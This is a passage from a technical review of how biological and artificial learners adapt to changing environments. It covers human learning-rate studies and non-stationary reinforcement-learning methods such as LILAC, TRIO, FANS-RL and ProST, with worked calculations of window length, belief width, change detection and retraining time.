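In the cleaner-fish simulations of Leimar and colleagues, estimating the rate of change gave the modest advantage described earlier, but learning something about new clients mattered much more than learning it at the ideal speed. When the simulated fish went from two kinds of client to ten, learners with flexible rates lost 7.5% of the available reward over the next 250 trials, and learners with constant rates lost 11.0%. Over 500 trials, the losses were 4.1% and 6.6%. Learners that ignored the new features and kept choosing by size alone would have lost about 22%.

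The flexible learners used an algorithm called Autostep, which raises a learning rate when successive corrections to an estimate go in the same direction and lowers it when they go in opposite directions. As described earlier, the first pattern is a sign of learning too slowly and the second of learning too quickly. Autostep doesn't estimate a hazard rate or a drift variance, and it doesn't require advance knowledge of how much of the variation comes from noise.

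The constant learners all had a rate of 0.04, the flexible learners' starting value. A better constant might have narrowed the gap.

The flexible learners' advantage in repeated reversals came from learning rates that rose sharply with each reversal. But when Leimar and colleagues replaced both stimuli with new ones every 100 trials, the flexible learners did not improve from one pair to the next. Autostep keeps a separate learning rate for each feature, such as a color or a shape, so the rate for every new feature started at 0.04. An agent with this design can learn that the value of blue changes often without learning that its environment as a whole changes often.

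The earlier grid of tracking errors also suggests a limit on how much estimating the drift variance could help. The learner tuned to the middle variance had an average error 37% above the minimum, and a perfect estimate could remove only that excess.

### Rate adaptation in people

Behrens and colleagues compared people's choices in stable and volatile conditions. In one phase of 120 trials, the probability that a given option was correct stayed at 75%. In another phase of 170 trials, it switched between 80% and 20% every 30 or 40 trials. They concluded that people assess volatility optimally and adjust their decisions to match. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reflected the estimated volatility.

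In the supplement to Behrens and colleagues' paper, the Bayesian learner predicted 87% of choices with no fitted learning parameters, compared with 85% for a model with one constant learning rate per person and 86% for a model with two. The Bayesian learner also had the best likelihood, so the evidence favors it, but most individual choices were not evidence for one model over another.

Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, reanalyzed these data with a model in which the learning rate depends on the size of the latest prediction error. The estimated learning rates for individual trials did not differ significantly between the stable and volatile phases. Because the model does not include earlier volatility, it could miss a real adjustment to the rate of change. Still, the disagreement shows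 that the result depends on how researchers define and fit a learning rate.

A stronger test is to give people different histories and then put them in the same new environment, as Wen, Geddert and colleagues (2023) did in *Transfer of Learned Cognitive Flexibility to Novel Stimuli and Task Sets*. In three online experiments with about 80 adults per group, participants sorted cards by a rule that changed either rarely or often. Everyone then moved to a phase in which the rule changed at an intermediate rate. People who had experienced frequent changes adapted faster to rule changes in the new phase, even when it used different rules or different stimuli.

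Both groups now faced changes at the same rate, so reacting to each change as it happens cannot explain this difference. They must have carried over an expectation about the rate of change from the earlier phase. Such an expectation helps if the new environment resembles the old one, but here neither group's expectation matched the new rate. The expectation also was not tied to particular stimuli, unlike the learning rates in Autostep, which are set separately for each feature.

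People can also store different learning rates for different places. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, participants fished for crabs at six locations around a virtual island. On each visit, the crabs gathered around a hidden point that stayed fixed until the participant left. At some locations, this point varied widely between visits and the crabs appeared close to it, so a single observation justified a large correction. At others, the point varied little and the crabs were widely scattered, so a small correction was best. The locations differed in noise and in how far the hidden point moved between visits, but not in how often it moved.

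The total variance was the same everywhere, so people could not tell from the first catch alone which kind of location they were at. If they corrected more after the first catch at one location than at another, they must have remembered something from earlier visits. The 50 participants in the first experiment and the 53 in the second made larger initial corrections where noise was low than where it was high.

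Participants built up this knowledge slowly. In the second experiment, they made 120 visits, half of them only two trials long. Initial learning rates did not differ significantly between the low-noise and high-noise locations during the first 30 visits, but they did during the next 30. In the second half of the experiment, the rates differed clearly between all three noise levels. Within a single visit, though, learning rates fell over a few trials as participants learned where the crabs were. The rates settled at around 0.3, whereas an ideal learner's rate would have kept falling towards zero, so participants remained too responsive to noise.

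By the end, participants didn't have to work out the right learning rate on each visit, because they could see where the boat had taken them. Storing a rate for each familiar place avoids much of the delay of re-estimating it, provided the learner can recognize the place without first having to infer it from outcomes.

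## Policies that track a hidden parameter

Training a network as one piece spreads the rate of change it assumes across all its weights, which makes that rate hard to find or alter. A more modular design has an encoder that infers the hidden parameter from recent experience, a transition model that predicts the parameter's next value, and a policy that chooses actions to suit the prediction. If the assumed rate is mainly in the encoder and transition model, an engineer can correct it there without changing the policy's weights.

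LILAC, the method of Xie and colleagues, has this structure. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot arm must reach a target that it cannot see. The target stays still for an episode of 150 steps and then moves a fixed distance around a circle. Between one episode and the next, the agent goes through three stages:

1. The encoder reads the finished episode and summarizes what it reveals about the target in a short list of numbers.
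2. The transition model, an LSTM network, predicts what those numbers will be in the next episode.
3. The policy receives the prediction along with its ordinary observations, and the prediction stays the same until the episode ends.

The arm can therefore move toward the new target before it has received any reward there. SLAC, an earlier method, has an encoder but no model of changes between episodes, so it had to infer each target from the first few steps of the episode, and its returns rose and fell as the target moved. Two standard algorithms without an encoder learned an average behavior for all targets.

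The training rate affects the transition model most directly. If the target moved 0.2 radians per episode in training, the model may have learned to add 0.2 radians to the last position. When the target instead moves 0.8 radians per episode, each prediction falls 0.6 radians short, even if the encoder located the last target perfectly.

How much history the encoder combines depends on how fast the environment changed in training. LILAC's training also penalizes encoder outputs that the transition model could not have predicted, so the encoder's summary of an episode may also be fitted to the sequence of targets seen in training.

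The policy depends least on the rate of change, because it receives only the current prediction. Xie and colleagues argue that such a policy should be less sensitive to this rate than one that must keep adapting its weights, if the changes resemble earlier ones.

### How much history to use

The simplest encoder averages the last $W$ observations. Suppose that the hidden value rises by $s$ at every step and that each observation has noise of variance $r$. The observations in the window are on average $(W+1)/2$ steps older than the value that the agent wants to predict, so the average falls short by $s(W+1)/2$. Adding the square of this lag to the variance of the averaged noise gives a squared error of

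$$\frac{r}{W} + \frac{s^2(W+1)^2}{4}$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when $W^2(W+1) = 2r/s^2$, which for long windows means

$$W \approx \left(\frac{2r}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the slope becomes five times as steep, the best window shrinks by a factor of $5^{2/3}$, or about 2.9. With a noise variance of 1, the best window is 27 steps for a slope of 0.01 and 9 steps for a slope of 0.05:

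| | Window of 27 | Window of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.114 |
| Slope 0.05 | 0.527 | 0.174 |

Keeping the long window in the fast world triples the error. Keeping the short one in the slow world doubles it.

Lee and colleagues find the same power of two-thirds in a much more general setting. Their agent predicts the rewards and dynamics of the next episode from the last $w$ episodes. The bound on its lost reward has one term that grows with $w$ and with the speed of change, and another that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{w}$. The best $w$ balances the two terms and is proportional to the speed of change to the power −2/3.

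The rule depends on how the parameter moves, though. For a random walk, the error of a long window is about $r/W + qW/3$, where $q$ is the variance of each step, so the best window is about $\sqrt{3r/q}$. If the typical step becomes five times as large, $q$ rises 25-fold and the best window shrinks fivefold, not threefold. An engineer who knows only that the environment is changing faster therefore cannot tell how much to shorten the window.

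Shortening the window doesn't require changing any weights. Run and Ding describe the frozen model as one part of a larger system, in which a separate pipeline selects the history the model receives. With a transformer, the pipeline can drop the oldest steps. With a recurrent encoder, it can reset the encoder to its initial state at every step and feed it only the last $W$ observations, though this takes more computation.

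As a side effect, a policy that always receives a short history may keep exploring as if every step were near the start of an episode. During training, it saw short histories only at the start, when exploring was most useful.

One window may not be enough if several things change at once. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes FANS-RL, which infers separate factors for changes in the dynamics and changes in the reward, and learns which parts of the environment each factor affects. In the window example, if two parameters have slopes of 0.01 and 0.05, the best single window is 11 steps long, and its total error is about 20% higher than with a separate window for each. Separate factors also let an engineer correct the assumed rate for one parameter without changing the others.

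Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on a simulated running robot. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the factored structure reduced performance the most. But in the test that varied both wind and target speed, the two changed at the same rate, so it did not measure whether separate factors help when parameters change at different rates. In that test, FANS-RL scored −36.2 and VariBAD, which infers the task afresh in each episode, scored −38.6. The difference was not statistically significant.

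An encoder can also track a single parameter at several time scales. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called WISDOM that does this. Its encoder produces one list of numbers per step. A second network splits the sequence of lists into a smooth trend and rapid details, then splits the trend again in the same way. This network's filters start as simple sums and differences of neighboring values, and training adjusts them. With the starting filters, the trend averages over 4 steps after two rounds of splitting and over 32 steps after five.

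Wang and colleagues report that faster change calls for more rounds, although too many made performance worse. They used two rounds in most tasks and five in two of them. This is consistent with the window calculation, in which faster change calls for shorter averages, because WISDOM keeps recent details from every round. An extra round therefore adds a slower component without removing the fast ones. The designer has to choose the number of rounds before training, so the frozen network cannot change it if the pace changes.

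### Refitting the transition model

A transition model that looks only at the current position cannot detect a new speed, because slow and fast targets pass through the same points on the circle. The speed has to be represented in the model's weights or in a memory of earlier positions. LILAC's transition model has such a memory because its LSTM carries its hidden state from one episode to the next. It could in principle learn to infer the speed from recent movements, but only if training included several speeds.

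The alternative is to fit a new transition model after training. For a target that moves steadily, this means estimating one number, the step per episode. If the encoder locates each target with an error of variance $v$, fitting a straight line through $n$ successive positions gives the step with a variance of

$$\frac{12\,v}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is $2v$ after two episodes and $0.1v$ after five. A few episodes are enough if the new speed is constant. If the speed keeps changing, a long series mixes old speeds with new ones, and the choice of window returns.

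*Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) goes further and leaves the transition model out of training. Its method, TRIO, trains an encoder and a policy on separate tasks that form no sequence. In each round of training, TRIO draws a random mean and variance, then draws the hidden parameter from a distribution with that mean and variance. The encoder uses this distribution and the agent's experience to compute a belief about the parameter, which the policy takes as input.

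At test time, the weights of both networks stay fixed. After each task, TRIO fits a Gaussian process to its estimates of all the past parameters and uses it to predict the next one, with a margin of error. The encoder starts the next task from this prediction instead of the random distribution used in training.

One test was a minigolf game in which the friction of the ground changed from task to task. The agent lost 1 point for each stroke that left the ball short of the hole and 100 points if the ball went past it. When friction rose and fell smoothly, TRIO did as well as a version that received the correct starting belief before every task. VariBAD, which did not forecast friction, began each episode with a soft stroke to test it. This worked well at low friction but wasted strokes at high friction.

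In a second sequence, friction rose gradually until repairs to the course suddenly lowered it. TRIO predicted that friction would keep rising, so after each repair it hit the ball too hard and sent it past the hole. It recovered within a few episodes. A Gaussian process that assumes smooth change can follow a new speed well and still fail at a jump, so refitting the transition model is not enough if the new model assumes the wrong kind of change.

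### Widening the belief

An agent can protect itself against bad predictions by making its starting belief less certain. Suppose that the transition model predicts the parameter with a variance of $P$, and that the agent then makes $n$ observations with a noise variance of $r$. Its estimate moves from the prediction towards the average of the observations by a fraction

$$\frac{nP}{nP + r}$$

With $r = 1$, five observations move the estimate a third of the way to their average under a narrow belief ($P = 0.1$) and 83% of the way under a wide one ($P = 1$). If the parameter has jumped to a value 3 units from the prediction, the expected squared error after five observations is 4.0 with the narrow belief and 0.39 with the wide one. If the prediction is as accurate as the narrow belief implies, the wide belief roughly doubles the expected squared error, from 0.067 to 0.142.

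A wider belief is useful only if the policy can respond to it. TRIO's policy receives both the mean and the variance of the belief, and its training covered narrow and wide beliefs. In minigolf, when the belief about friction is wide, the policy should begin with a soft stroke, because going past the hole is penalized much more heavily than taking an extra stroke. LILAC's policy receives one sample from the prediction, with no measure of its uncertainty. Widening the prediction would make the samples vary more, and the policy would act on each one as if it were correct.

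A second version of TRIO, which uses Thompson sampling, did much worse in the smooth minigolf sequence than the version whose policy received the whole belief. At low friction, even small errors in the estimate sent the ball past the hole. However, the simpler Thompson sampling policy did best of all the methods on a simulated running robot with a changing target speed.

Poiani and colleagues also made the encoder less dependent on good predictions. Because early predictions at test time are often poor, they added training runs in which the encoder started from a wrong distribution, and this improved performance. The method does not require knowing the future rate of change. The encoder learns how much weight to give observations that disagree with the prediction, which helps whether the error comes from a new speed, a jump or too little data.

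### Detecting a change and starting again

When the parameter jumps, it may be better to discard the old belief than to widen it. The agent needs a rule for deciding when a jump has happened. In the two-lever example, it can keep a score while it pulls A. A miss is three times as likely if the levers have reversed, so each miss adds one point. Each payout subtracts one, but the score never falls below zero. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent concludes that the levers have reversed.

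The table gives the average delay if the score is at zero when the reversal happens, and the average wait for a false alarm if no reversal ever happens.

| Threshold | Trials to detect a reversal | Trials until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 72 |
| 4 | 7 | 232 |
| 5 | 9 | 716 |
| 6 | 11 | 2,172 |

Each extra point on the threshold adds about two trials of delay and makes false alarms about three times rarer. If the levers reverse once in 100 trials, a threshold of 3 could produce more false alarms than there are reversals, while a threshold of 5 produces roughly one false alarm for every seven reversals. If the levers reverse once in ten trials, a threshold of 5 is too slow, because there is a 61% chance that the levers will reverse again before the agent notices the first reversal.

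The threshold can therefore also implicitly encode an assumed rate of change. Unlike the weights of a recurrent network, it is a single number that an engineer can lower after training.

A frozen recurrent network can start again if the detector restores the activity the network had at the beginning of each training episode, a state that training has prepared it to start from. But a full reset also erases information that is still correct, including any evidence the network has gathered about how often changes occur. A separate program could keep that evidence through the reset.

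Storing old beliefs may also help if earlier conditions return. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier method, MBCD, that uses change detection to decide whether to learn a new policy or reuse one it has already trained.

Detecting a change in the environment is harder when rewards also vary for other reasons. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on simulated robot-arm tasks in which the target moved during the episode. SeCBAD, which uses rewards to detect changes, succeeded 37% of the time at pressing a button, compared with 99% for WISDOM. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, while the agent was still learning by trial and error, rewards fluctuated too much to show when the target had moved. On another task, pressing a handle, SeCBAD succeeded 94% of the time.

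FANS-RL assumes that sudden changes come at known steps, and it updates its estimate of the hidden factors only then. LILAC assumes that the hidden parameter changes only between episodes. Neither method has to work out when a change occurred, which is often the hardest part when the rate of change is unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues suggest extending LILAC to unannounced changes by adding change detection.

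### Did the tests use new rates?

These methods differ both in what they assume about the hidden parameter and in how much they go on learning after training.

| Method | Assumed movement of the hidden parameter | Parts that learn during the test | Training and test rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILAC | Between episodes, to a value that depends on the current one | All three | Apparently the same |
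| TRIO | Between tasks, in a pattern that past values reveal | Transition model | No sequence in training, so no training rate |
| FANS-RL | Several factors, each predictable from current values, with sudden changes at known steps | All three | Apparently the same |
| WISDOM | Within episodes, at random intervals, in a way that depends on the past | None | No difference reported |

Xie and colleagues moved the robot arm's target by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode and found that LILAC's performance depended little on the speed. LILAC kept training all three of its parts during these runs, and it seems to have learned each speed separately. The result therefore shows that LILAC can learn at any of the four speeds, but it doesn't show that an agent trained at one speed would cope with another.

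FANS-RL had the highest return at every speed that Feng and colleagues tested, and its lead over the other methods grew as the environment changed faster. The same caution applies here, though, because FANS-RL also kept updating its model and policy throughout.

WISDOM's weights appear to have been fixed during testing, but the measure of change is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues define the degree of non-stationarity as the share of the total duration that lies outside an average stable period:

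$$\frac{T - \bar{T}_h}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total duration and $\bar{T}_h$ the average length of a stable period. They give degrees of 0.99 for the robot arm and 0.7 for a simulator of diabetes treatment. If stable periods averaged 60 steps in both, as their general description suggests, these figures imply total durations of 6,000 and 200 steps. The parameter would then change equally often per step in the two tasks, despite the very different scores.

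Most methods did worse as this measure rose within a task, and WISDOM's performance was the steadiest. Wang and colleagues do not report training an agent at one setting and testing it at another.

TRIO comes closest to a real test because it was evaluated on sequences that its networks had not seen in training. It shows that a frozen encoder and policy can work with a transition model fitted afterwards. But TRIO had not learned a rate of change during training, so the test cannot show how much performance an agent loses when it assumes the wrong rate, or how much of that loss refitting would recover.

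An agent that models how the parameter changes can also do worse than one that only reacts to change, if its predictions are wrong. In the robot-arm tests of Wang and colleagues, TRIO succeeded only 33% of the time at pressing a handle, while the recurrent network RL², which has no separate transition model, succeeded 95% of the time. TRIO assumes that the parameter stays fixed during each task, but in these tests it changed partway through at random times. Wang and colleagues also point to the difficulty of choosing a suitable form for the Gaussian process.

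Some of the tasks in this comparison hardly required tracking. A standard algorithm with no encoder closed a door every time, even though the target kept moving. A high score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent can follow a hidden parameter.

A more informative experiment would train a three-part agent at 0.2 radians per episode, freeze it, and test it at 0.8. The experimenter could refit only the transition model, measure how much performance recovers, and then give the frozen policy the true target position. If the policy then performed as well as one trained at the new speed with the same information, the remaining loss would come from the encoder or the transition model. If it did worse, that gap would come from the policy.

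### When the policy no longer fits

A policy can be wrong for a new rate even when its belief about the hidden parameter is right. Suppose an agent can run a check that reduces its reward by 3 units but then earns it an extra 0.1 per step until the parameter next changes. At a hazard rate of 0.01, the benefit lasts 100 steps on average and adds 10 units, for a net gain of 7. At a hazard rate of 0.1, it adds only 1 unit. A policy trained at the lower rate would keep running the check after every change and lose about 2 units each time.

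A better encoder or transition model could stop this problem only if the policy also received the rate of change as an input and had trained on several rates. Otherwise, the policy's weights have to change.

The same is true when the environment begins to change in a new way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model built while gravity was changing would not perform well if the wind began to change instead. The model has no factor that represents wind, and its policy was not trained to use one.

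How quickly an agent adapts by updating its weights depends on the algorithm. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep learning while their environment gradually shifts. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, adapted faster than Q-learning and gained the most from an exploration strategy that responds to the shifts. Their advantage has limits, though, since one of the two algorithms that settled on an average behavior in Xie and colleagues' tests was a policy-gradient method.

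The environment also keeps changing during an update. Lee and colleagues address the resulting trade-off between a better policy and a less accurate prediction with a method called ProST, which works in a cycle:

1. The agent completes an episode and receives a noisy reading of the parameter that is changing.
2. A forecasting model predicts the parameter's value at the start of the next episode.
3. The agent trains its policy in a simulation of the predicted environment until that episode begins.

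A simple calculation shows how long to train. Suppose that an untrained policy loses 10 units of reward per episode compared with the best one, and that each second of training removes 30% of the remaining loss. Suppose also that each second of delay adds $k$ units of loss because the prediction becomes less accurate. After $D$ seconds of training, the total loss is

$$10 \times 0.7^D + kD$$

When the cost of delay $k$ is 0.2, the best training time is about 8.1 seconds. When $k$ is 1, it is about 3.6 seconds. Under this formula, each fivefold increase in $k$ subtracts about 4.5 seconds from the best training time, until no time is left. Lee and colleagues derive a similar logarithmic rule for the case where the amount of change between episodes grows in proportion to the training time. If this change does not grow with training time, their rule is to use all the time available.

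They also varied the training time in a simulation while keeping the environment's speed fixed. Across five settings, the agent made from 38 to 190 updates to its policy between episodes. It did best at or near 152, the second-longest setting.

Forecasting helped in some tasks but not all. At the fastest of five speeds, ProST scored 2.81 with a simulated swimming robot, compared with 0.10 for a similar method that learned a model of the environment but did not forecast changes. With a hopping robot, the scores were 102.5 and 96.9. With a running robot, they were almost identical, at about −20.5. Unlike many agents, these received a reading of the changing parameter after every episode. An agent that had to infer the parameter from rewards would probably forecast less accurately.

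Retraining stops being worthwhile if the environment changes fast enough. In the calculation above, the first moments of training reduce the loss by about 3.6 units per second. If each second of delay adds more loss than that, the agent does better to skip training and act at once with its existing weights.
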